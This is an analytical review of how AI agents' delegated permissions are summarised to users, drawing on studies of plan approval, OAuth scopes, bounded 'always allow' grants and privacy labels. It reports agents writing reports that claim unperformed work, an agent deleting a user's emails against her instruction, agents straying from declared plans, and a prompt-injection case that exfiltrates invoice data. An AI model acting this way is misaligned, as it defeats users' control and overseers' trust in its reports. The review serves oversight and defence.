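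The researchers also tried to make people think about the plan before giving their final verdict. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of its steps, others had to consider what would happen if an important step failed, and a third group did both. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed responses than those who considered failures, but none of the groups did reliably better than people who just clicked "Proceed". Participants found the questions about failure more helpful, even though those who answered them did worse. The ranking of the groups is uncertain, because an adjusted analysis in the same paper gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, the reverse of the raw result.

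Both experiments tested whether people could find mistakes in how an agent would do a task. Overreach is a different problem, since a competent step can still use authority that the person never meant to give. There seems little reason to expect people to be better at noticing overreach than mistakes, unless the plan points it out.

### Why do people reject so many plans?

Figures from real use look more encouraging. Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more often.

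There are good reasons to think people decide better when asked before the agent starts. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and it arrives when the user has just been thinking about the task. It also appears once, instead of every few seconds. Users who reject two plans in five must be looking at some of them, unless they are rejecting plans at random.

But people can read a plan closely without thinking about what it authorizes the agent to do. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different software library, or because it reminds her of something she forgot to mention. The new plan might give the agent just as much access as the old one. If the translator saw a plan for her expenses, she might ask for train tickets to go under "travel" without wondering why the agent needed to send messages.

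An experiment with spreadsheets supports this second reading. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, once with a planning stage and once without. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday. Ten people (42 percent) changed the first plan they saw. This is close to Anthropic's figure, but the sample was small and the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. People used the planning stage mainly to work out what they wanted from the spreadsheet.

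People stated most of their requirements before they saw a plan. The agent asked about anything unclear, and people answered 88 of the 99 questions. On average, they expressed 4.1 requirements in their answers and 0.7 after reading the plan. Their finished spreadsheets were much the same with or without planning, but most people preferred to plan. Fourteen praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, though only two edited the plan directly.

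Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it valuable in itself. That seems fair for a household budget, where the result was equally good and people enjoyed the process more. But a feeling of control would be a poor reason to rely on plan approval for safety, since people could feel in control without checking anything. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the planning feature to Excel, so they had some interest in finding a benefit.

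The gap between 39 and 3 percent is also partly due to plans containing many steps, any of which can lead a user to reject the whole plan. If users looked no more closely at plans than at prompts and objected to 3 percent of individual steps, they would reject 19 percent of seven-step plans and 39 percent of 16-step plans. Refusing a prompt may also stop the work, whereas rejecting a plan usually just produces another one. Kumar and colleagues also note that most products let users choose when to plan, so the people who see plans may be the ones who most want to discuss the task.

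Anthropic does not say why users reject plans, so neither interpretation is certain. The figure is good evidence that people engage with a plan as a description of the work, but not yet that they use it to limit what the agent does. To test this, a company could add an unnecessary step to some plans, such as reading private messages, and see whether users rejected those plans more often.

Some plans no longer reach a person. In January 2026, Google gave its coding agent Jules a second agent that criticises and improves every plan that needs no human approval (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google reports 9.5 percent fewer task failures. This helps if plan review is meant to improve the work, but a plan can succeed at its task and still go beyond what the user wanted. Even a plan the user has approved may change when the agent runs into difficulties, so *Let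 the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when this happens.

### No one has tested a full manifest

No published experiment appears to show people a full authority manifest before they delegate a task and then measure what they decide. Yan's four rules come closest, but they covered only kinds of action, not accounts, spending limits or end dates. People also wrote them as general rules rather than as permissions for a task they could already see.

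Two other studies partly test whether people decide better when asked before the agent starts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four displays, ranging from a conventional prompt to one that explained how an action would combine with earlier ones. But they approved actions during the work rather than granting authority beforehand. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people each completed three tasks in which they wrote a limit in their own words and then used a real agent while software enforced it. This is much closer to delegation, but those tasks had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the limits led to better decisions.

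*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people which data they would let an agent have in invented scenarios. It first asked about their privacy concerns and warned them that the agent might collect unnecessary data, which could both have made them more cautious than usual. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said an agent should never take, so answers to invented scenarios are a poor guide to what people approve in practice.

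A manifest might work better than Yan's rules because it applies to a single task. The translator could notice that "send messages for you" doesn't match "sort my expenses", while someone setting a rule for every future task has no specific task to check it against. But a manifest would probably also need an "ask me first" option for permissions the task might not need. If people chose that option for most lines, as Yan's participants did, they would again be making the important decisions in runtime prompts.

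## Can a summary written in advance describe what the agent will do?

Even if the translator reads and understands all five lines of her manifest, her approval is only as good as the manifest, and whoever writes it faces a trade-off between accuracy and detail. A broad line like "Read your mail" will almost certainly prove accurate, but she learns little from it about the next 30 days. She would learn far more from "Total the 40 receipts in this folder", but the agent may find that three receipts are missing and look for them in her mail.

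### What a scope leaves out

Much of the vagueness comes from the scopes. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), an OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as sending mail, but a task requires a particular operation, such as sending the quarter's total to one accountant. The mail service checks only that the agent's token covers the type of operation, so it can't distinguish a message the task requires from any other message.

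Permission to read files doesn't restrict why an agent reads them or who it shares their contents with. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, so the agent is too, but most people in the channel are not. The agent could disclose salaries there without exceeding its permissions. The summary "Can access payroll data" would be accurate, but the officer might approve it while thinking only of their own questions.

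End dates are often missing as well. OAuth allows a time limit on a token but doesn't require it to be short. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) found that A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with one another, imposes no strict expiry on tokens for sensitive operations.

The scope a user sees also depends on the developer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analyses Google's published tables of the scopes that authorise each operation in 517 of its programming interfaces. When any of several scopes would authorise an operation, Google lets the developer choose. Two apps that do the same thing can therefore show users different permission summaries.

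Developers and companies often grant far more permissions than anyone uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. A complete, accurate list of those permissions would have consisted almost entirely of things the accounts never did. The figure comes from a vendor and doesn't cover consumer agents, so the gap for a mailbox or calendar could be much smaller.

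Narrower grants are technically possible. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists extensions to OAuth that restrict a token to a named service or attach structured details to a request, which could include a payee and an amount. But *Beyond OAuth* argues that finer scopes can't fully solve the problem, because some limits depend on the task. If the translator tells her agent to pay the amount on an invoice, the grant can't specify that amount until someone has opened the invoice.

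### Steps the agent chooses along the way

An agent usually picks its next action after seeing the result of the last one, so it may not be possible to tell at the start what it will need. In the plan experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan (33 percent) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. Such errors are easy to miss in a summary, since "make a payment" is still accurate when the money goes to the wrong person. The agent ran on an old model, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often current agents fail.

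More recent models still depart from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-sized open models, which wrote a plan and then worked freely with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out, in order, every step the researchers could check.

| Test | Runs that kept to the plan, by model |
|---|---|
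| Household tasks in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Tasks on recorded websites | 28–45% |
| Fixing software bugs | 12–25% |
| Tasks on working websites | 42–68% |

Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. In the simulated home, they kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven. These figures are rough, because two people who checked a sample of runs by hand often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to the plan. The strongest commercial models might do better.

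The test penalized skipped steps but not extra actions between the planned ones. Extra actions matter more than skipped steps to someone granting authority. An agent could follow every step of a plan for sorting expenses, read private messages along the way, and still pass.

In real coding work, agents' plans also gave an incomplete and partly inaccurate account of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and a log, agents never carried out 27.7 percent of the planned steps, on average. A typical plan had about six steps and a typical session about 59 actions, so most of what an agent did would have been missing from its plan even if it had followed every step.

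However, developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Many departures were probably sensible adjustments. A list of steps is a poor permission summary because an agent that works well will often depart from it. Limits on data, recipients and spending can stay accurate while the steps change.

A plan can strongly influence an agent without limiting what the agent is able to do. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, changed a plan's instruction about which of two pieces of information to look up first, and the agent's choice shifted by about 60 to 99 percentage points. That experiment measured an early choice, and a plan's influence may fade over a long task. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent on older models and describe the plan as "only advisory".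 Agents departed from it less when the software repeated the plan every five steps.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Some harm comes from a combination of actions that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the proposed action itself. A cumulative violation is evident only when the action is considered together with earlier ones.

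In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But sending the file would give the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold.

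The user's instruction was clear, and a permission summary could have repeated it word for word. But it is hard to check at the last step whether the agent followed the instruction, because the request to send the file doesn't show where the file's contents came from. An agent could also create the same file by mistake, without an attack.

The paper proposes a monitor that records what each file was made from. When the agent copies invoice rows into report.csv, the monitor records the invoices as sources of that file. Legitimate totals come from the same invoices, so the monitor must also check how the agent produced the file. It then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

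In scripted tests, the monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of how earlier steps added up. The researchers also used the monitor to block actions by an agent built on a small, older model. The agent then did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 hostile runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Legitimate completions fell further, to 76.7 percent, when the monitor could see only part of what had happened and blocked every uncertain action.

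Few products could check a limit on combined actions today. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named these limits as one of the main unsolved problems.

Ordinary manifests list permissions one at a time, so they don't show what those permissions allow in combination. The translator has to work out for herself that an agent allowed to read her bank records and send messages can also send those records to anyone. With two sources of data and one way to send it, she has only two combinations to consider, but with ten sources and five ways to send data, she has 50.

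### Turning tools into plain words

Someone must also describe an agent's tools in phrases such as "spend money" or "delete something". Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets outside services offer tools with names and descriptions. No central authority checks that the descriptions are complete.

Yan's classifier for real tools does this job automatically. It is a language model that reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels what the tool can do. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 to refine the classifier's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

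The classifier's action labels exactly matched the human ones for 69 percent of the unseen tools, and it got the main action right for 90 percent. If it recognised that a tool could edit files but missed that it could also delete them, it might get the main action right without matching the human labels exactly. If an agent had ten unseen tools and the errors were independent, the classifier would have about a 35 percent chance of getting all ten main actions right.

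Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier would have missed 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11 percent, because the classifier often assigned high confidence to wrong labels. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels on different runs.

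The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the classifier would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary set. Its labels exactly matched the human labels for 72.5 percent of the 120 tools, compared with 43.3 percent for a keyword search and 16.7 percent for a method that used broad levels like OAuth scopes. Yan still considers the classifier "not reliable enough" to serve as a security boundary on its own.

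Even if the classifier agreed perfectly with the human labels, it would have two limitations. First, the people who labelled the tools also relied on the descriptions, so a misleading description could have misled them. Second, the classifier gives each tool a single label before anyone uses it. A tool that runs commands can list the files in a folder or erase them, and the label can't show which it will do next.

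### Agents that describe their own work

A company could instead let the agent explain in its own words what it intends to do, as in plan approval. The user then relies on that explanation matching what the agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether agents' accounts are faithful by comparing their plans and final reports with the log of actions that the surrounding software records automatically.

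On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical report made four claims about 59 actions, and few readers want to read about every file an agent opened. It is more worrying that, although reports tended to match what agents had done when they followed their plans, the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead.

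Some reports also included results that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared copy of the project, when it had only checked their status.

We can't tell how common such errors are. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36, but they drew the sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They also had a language model judge these claims, but its judgments matched the human coding so poorly that they drew no conclusions from its error rate. Their comparison of plans and reports is more reliable but coarse, because they sorted all actions into six types. It doesn't show whether any agent meant to mislead.

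The study didn't cover permission summaries, but an agent's report can affect what the user permits next. If the translator reads that her agent "sorted 212 expenses", she may renew its access for another month, unaware that it also opened letters from her doctor. The software that issues permissions and records actions is a better source than the agent for both the manifest and the account of how the agent used its permissions. The agent could still explain why it needs each permission.

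### The deleted inbox

Even an accurate summary doesn't limit an agent unless some part of the system enforces it. The safety researcher in Yan's opening example was Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

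Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of her messages ordering the agent to stop. Ahmed (2026), in the Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her account of being unable to stop the agent with her phone and running to her computer.

The failure occurred during "compaction", according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and an instruction can get lost. That would explain why the agent followed the rule on a small inbox but not on a large one. But the news accounts rely on Yue's posts, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

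Yue understood the limit because she had written it herself. But it existed only as text for the model to read, so the agent could still delete her mail. If the agent's access token had allowed reading but not deleting, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, whether or not the limit was still in the model's context. Software between the agent and the mail service could also have held each deletion until she approved it.

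Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which fixed rules or the user's own answers decide whether an action may run, without a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner call the weaker arrangement "best-effort compliance from the agent". None of the 21 systems fully combined deterministic enforcement with precise rules and little effort for the user.

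### Tasks that a summary can describe

One response to these problems is to give an agent narrow permissions for each task, enforce them in software and revoke them when the task is done. However capable the agent is, it can't misuse a credential that the system never issued. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this approach is now practical. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions at that moment.

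This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory or honesty. But it assumes that the agent has no other credential with the same power, and that the software can tell what the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad. The agent gets stuck or has to ask for more access if the estimate is too narrow, and the user is again approving a permission as general as "read your mail" if it is too broad.

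The estimate should be most reliable when the user can name the data, the permitted changes and any recipients before work starts. Sorting expenses can meet that standard with a different manifest:

- read the Receipts folder and one bank account's transactions from July to September
- create one spreadsheet in a private folder
- send, buy and delete nothing
- access ends tonight

The agent could open the receipts in any order and revise its plan several times without making any line of the summary inaccurate. It can't send anything, so no combination of permitted steps could pass the translator's bank records to a client. But this would require her bank to offer access to a single account for a limited period, which many services may not do.

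Other tasks fit less well, as these invented examples show.

| Task | What the user can fix in advance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a folder of documents | Files to read, place to save | Order of the work |
| Book a taxi to the airport | Company, time, maximum price | Exact fare |
| Answer clients' email | Mailbox, list of clients | Content of each message |
| Fix a software bug | Project folder | Commands and their effects |
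| Arrange a holiday | Total budget | Sellers, purchases, who gets personal data |

An accurate and useful summary is realistic for the first two tasks, but the others need a different arrangement. A coding agent can work on a copy of the project with no internet connection, so the summary can state firm limits without predicting each command. For email, a first grant could let the agent read messages and write drafts, and a second could let it send one finished draft to one named client. The second summary would be precise because the message already exists. But someone with 30 clients to answer would face 30 approvals, with all the problems of runtime prompts.

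## Which ways of presenting authority improve understanding and decisions?

The translator with 30 client emails to approve can get an exact prompt for each one, but she still has to spot the bad one. The user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much the design of the screen helps. In the study, 80 volunteers reviewed actions that an agent proposed while handling email and calendars, cloud documents and purchases. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions, and used one of four screens:

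- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- a detailed prompt that also gave the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient
- a log that added the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order
- a "ledger" that contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the result of approving

For example, one agent copied raw invoice rows into a file for an auditor who should have received only totals. The ledger quoted the user's instruction at the top and showed the file's history next to the pending transfer. A statement just above the buttons combined the history and the transfer: the agent had made the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. People could open the records behind this statement. The screen did not label the transfer a violation, so people still had to compare it with the instruction themselves.

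| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total drop. Legitimate approvals fell by only about four points, so people mostly got better at telling good actions from bad ones. By contrast, making people type out key words had also deterred many from accepting a harmless request.

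The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. The rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After statistical adjustment the difference was 7.9 points, but the plausible range ran from about 20 points lower to 4 points higher, so the ledger may not have reduced unsafe approvals at all. The gain in comprehension was just as uncertain. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision, although the plausible range for that saving came close to zero.

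The ledger did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

All these rates are probably better than a company could expect in practice. Half of the proposed actions were bad, and judging them was the volunteers' only job. Anthropic's testers, who were busy with other work, approved dangerous commands far more often. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The ledger also takes about 17 seconds longer per decision than a conventional prompt, or 14 minutes a day for someone who answers 50 prompts. That delay might be reasonable before an agent sends a file to an outsider, but few people would accept it each time an agent opened a folder.

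### Limits inside "always allow"

A company can also show fewer prompts by letting people approve a group of similar actions. The usual "always allow" button does this crudely, because it covers a whole tool. Someone who uses it to let an agent email a brochure to a customer has also allowed the agent to email any file to anyone.

*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, software that sits between an agent and its tools and turns "always allow" into a grant with boundaries. It describes each action by four properties:

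- **Source:** where the data comes from, such as one file, the folder around it or anywhere on the computer
- **Destination:** where the data goes, such as the agent's own context, the local network or the public internet
- **Sensitivity:** whether the data comes from a place that the user marked as sensitive, or from something the agent made out of such data
- **Effect:** what the action does, such as read, write, delete or run a program

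Suppose that a user has approved the boundary (S, D, T, E), and the agent then proposes an action with the properties (s, d, t, e). The approval covers the new action only if

s ⊑ S and d ⊑ D and t ⊑ T and e ⊑ E,

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". If any of the four comparisons fails and no other rule applies, ConLeash asks the user again.

If the translator has always allowed her agent to read files in her receipts folder, the agent can open another receipt there without a prompt. Reading her client contracts would fail the test because the source is different, and deleting a receipt would fail because the effect is different. Sending a receipt to a website would fail because the data would go to a new destination, even though she let the agent read the file.

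When ConLeash asks for permission, it offers broader and narrower options, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. Users can also write rules that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to an external recipient. A language model translates each action into the four properties and can get them wrong, but the comparison follows fixed rules.

The researchers tested ConLeash with 16 people, who each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. Participants chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited version in 13.3 percent of decisions with the ordinary buttons. Because of earlier approvals, they were not prompted for 41.9 percent of the agent's actions. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

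Beforehand, only three of the 16 had said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. These are self-reports, but they point to the main advantage of bounded grants, which is that a hasty approval does less damage if it covers one folder rather than every file on the computer.

It is less clear whether ConLeash helped people make better decisions. Four of the six tasks included overreach, such as emailing confidential revenue data to outside contractors. The researchers report how often people chose a lasting grant, but not how often they refused the overreach with each set of buttons. They also did not test comprehension directly. Participants rated how well they had understood what they were authorising, with a median of 5 out of 5 for ConLeash and 4 for the ordinary buttons. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding,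 as Yan's experiment with standing rules showed.

In the same study, the researchers described four cases in which an "always allow" grant let an agent go further than the user had intended. In each case, most participants had not expected this. The bounded version may therefore be closer to what many people think the ordinary button does.

Boundaries also create new prompts. The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions collected from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary, an average of about 5.6 per session. With an unlimited grant, it would have flagged none. But the researchers labelled the crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and we don't know how many the developers would have minded.

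ConLeash also can't express some limits that matter in a manifest, such as allowing something only for today. Participants wrote 48 limits in their own words, and the system failed to enforce three of them, such as "don't touch my photos", because they were too vague. A reader would understand that sentence at once but would still have to decide whether it forbids making a backup.

### Labels for comparing apps

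Standardized labels are an older way to make permissions easier to understand. A "privacy nutrition label" lists what a product does with personal data in a fixed format, much as a food label lists sugar and fat. The idea caught on among researchers after Kelley and colleagues published a study of it in 2009, according to *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet for Android Telehealth App* (Frik, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). Later research found that such labels could help people find and understand information that is buried in the long text of ordinary privacy policies.

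However, a standard format does not guarantee understanding. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested six companies' policies on 749 internet users in three formats: ordinary prose, a short standard summary in front of the full policy, and a standardised report in brief bullet points. Participants could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any format. They answered questions faster with the standard formats than with prose, but the short summary made them less accurate. The bulleted report helped with harder questions. Policies with better readability scores did not produce better answers, so simpler sentences alone are unlikely to make a manifest understandable.

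Permission information may help more when people see it before choosing an app. Android's old permission screen appeared after someone had already picked one. *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh, 2013) tested "Privacy Facts", a short display that people saw while they were still comparing apps. In a lab study with 20 people and an online experiment with 366, the display helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions. It was also clearer than the old screen, so timing may not explain the whole effect.

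The equivalent for agents would be a label that people see while they compare agents or decide whether to connect a mailbox. They can then refuse one agent's terms by choosing another, whereas later they would have to give up on a task they have already started. But a short label can also lead people to judge an app by the number of permissions. Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, points out that someone might just count the ticks in the Privacy Facts display, although a malicious app can do great harm with only two permissions. An agent could do such harm with just the permissions to read a mailbox and send messages.

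Apple's and Google's app stores have since adopted privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves. Apple has required them for new and updated apps since December 2020. In *I would not install an app with this label*, Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) call this the first large-scale use of privacy nutrition labels. Google followed in 2022 with its Data Safety sections.

Frik and colleagues tested Google's labels with 855 people in the United States. Each participant read the store's description of one of ten telehealth apps, answered questions about what it did with data, then read its label and answered again. The survey kept both the description and the label on screen for at least 90 seconds, so people had time to read them. The researchers then compared the answers with measurements of the data the apps actually sent.

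The app privacy labels changed what people expected of an app and how likely they were to use it. They often made people more confident that they understood the app's data practices, but did not necessarily make their expectations more accurate, partly because the labels were incomplete, vague and sometimes confusing. Earlier interview studies also found that some people thought the app store had written the labels. People could make the same mistake about an agent's manifest, so it should name its author and identify the limits that software enforces.

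### Examples from the user's own data

A permission can also seem harmless because it is abstract. In an online survey about everyday internet use, Harbach asked people to name risks and their possible consequences. People often just repeated the risk as its consequence. For example, some said the consequence of a hacked account was that their account would be hacked.

Harbach and three colleagues redesigned Android's permission screen around the data on the user's own phone. Next to the permission for stored files, the screen said the app could delete the user's photos and showed some of them, changing the picture every second and a half. The contacts permission showed three of the user's contacts, and the location permission showed a satellite image of where the user was. The screen picked examples at random each time, partly to reduce habituation. In pilot tests, contacts, calls and photos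 provoked the strongest reactions, so the researchers put those permissions first and technical ones, such as access to the phone's identifying number, near the end.

In a laboratory study and an online study, people who saw a screen with personal examples paid significantly more attention to the permissions than those who saw the standard screen. A considerable number also reconsidered an app they had already decided to install. This is encouraging for an authority manifest, because people also see it after deciding what they want done.

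Harbach also found that unpleasant feelings can increase attention, which makes the result harder to apply to agents. A phone owner alarmed by one app can usually install a similar one, but someone who wants an agent to sort her mail has to let it read some of that mail. A permission screen that displays her most private messages might scare her into refusing reasonable access. Designers would need to check that personal examples prevent more unwise grants of access than reasonable ones.

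Personal details don't always attract attention either. Harbach describes an experiment by Serge Egelman on the dialog for logging in to other websites with Facebook. Showing people the details a website would receive, such as their relationship status, made no difference, and most ignored the dialog out of habit. Harbach suggests this was because people had already shared those details with at least one online service, whereas the photos and call logs on their phones were still private. If he is right, examples should work best for data the person has never shared, such as bank records or letters from a doctor.

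### More confidence without more accuracy

A clear display can also make people trust a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In the first, 12 people used the agent's usual display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Ten of twelve attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets ended in a wrong answer. The agent often estimated a child's price that it could not find, and only half of the people affected noticed.

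The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. People caught 65 percent of wrong answers with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 39 percent with a flowchart of the steps. The study tested each design on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When people explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in He and colleagues' plan experiment trusted flawed plans for much the same reason.

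For the third study, the researchers combined the best parts into one interface. It showed each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants checked four answers with it and four with the usual display. Two answers in each set were wrong.

| | Usual display | New interface |
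|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people caught an error (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more of the correct answers. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster, but they were also much more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, the differences in speed and confidence are both uncertain. The increase in misplaced confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

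The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. One participant doubted the ticks because they all seemed to be presented as completely certain, while others relied heavily on them.

This may also explain why the ledger study's results were more encouraging. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but the researchers assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. They want a further study with wrong or incomplete statements, to see whether people catch them. Until someone runs it, we can't tell whether people were checking the ledger's evidence or trusting its conclusion.

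Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied finished work, not permission requests, so their result may not apply exactly. But an agent-written manifest has the same weakness. A neat explanation of why the task needs access to private messages could make an unnecessary permission look justified, and a tick beside it would make it look even more so.

### One line, written three ways

The translator's original manifest included the line "read your mail". Suppose her agent does need some access to her mail, because a few receipts exist only as emails. The company could describe that access in three ways.

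| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Technical scope | mail.read |
| Category | Read your mail |
| Consequence with limits | You asked: "Sort my expenses from July to September." To look for missing receipts, the agent can open any email you received in those months, including "Your test results" from your doctor. It can't send, change or delete email. Access ends tonight. |

The first version suits a programmer but would mean little to most users. The second uses ordinary words, so most people who looked at it would probably understand the gist but not the exact limits, as with phone permissions.

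The third version starts by quoting the user's request, as the ledger did, so that she can check the permission against the task. The study tested the quoted request only together with a full history of the agent's actions, so we don't know how much quoting the request helps by itself.

The next line states what the agent can open. It says "any email" because a search for receipts may require access to every message from those months, and a promise to read only receipts would be false if no software enforced it. In the four-screen study, people approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw the exact file and recipient. But they were judging one pending action, and this line describes access the agent may use in many ways. No one appears to have tested whether specific details also help people judge this broader kind of access.

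The doctor's email follows Harbach's approach by showing the translator that "any email" includes messages unrelated to her expenses. However, Harbach tested personal examples with phone apps, not agents, and this example might lead her to refuse access that she would accept on reflection.

The line then states what the agent can't do, so the translator doesn't have to guess it from what is missing, as people in the coffee-shop study had to. This also needs testing with agents. The end date makes the permission temporary, which phone users sometimes wanted. We also don't know whether people would notice the date or remember it later.

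In place of a single Approve button, the app could offer bounded choices, as ConLeash does:

- only emails with "receipt" or "invoice" in the subject
- all email from July to September
- no email

The first choice would miss some receipts but keep the agent away from most private messages. The ConLeash study suggests that people will use such options when a prompt interrupts the work, but it did not test them in a manifest shown before the work starts.

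The third version's drawback is its length. It has more than 40 words, compared with three in the second, so a manifest with five such lines would run to over 200 words and start to resemble a licence agreement. The company could keep the full wording for permissions that need a real decision and describe the rest in a few words. But it would have to choose which permissions get the full wording, and a wrong choice could hide the line the translator most needed to read.

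## How can understanding of delegated authority be measured?

Researchers have measured whether people notice a permission summary, understand it, can predict what it allows, and act on it. The best summary may depend on which of these is measured. If the company in the last example tested its three descriptions of mail access on users, the shortest might get the most readers, while the longest might produce the most correct answers in a quiz. Neither result would show whether the translator stops her agent from emailing bank records to a client.

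### Signs that someone noticed

Software can record how long a summary stays on screen before the user approves it. Reading 200 words takes most people most of a minute, so someone who approves a new summary of that length in three seconds hasn't read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the user did read it, because they may have been answering the phone. Eye tracking can show whether they were looking at the summary, but a person can look at a line without thinking about it.

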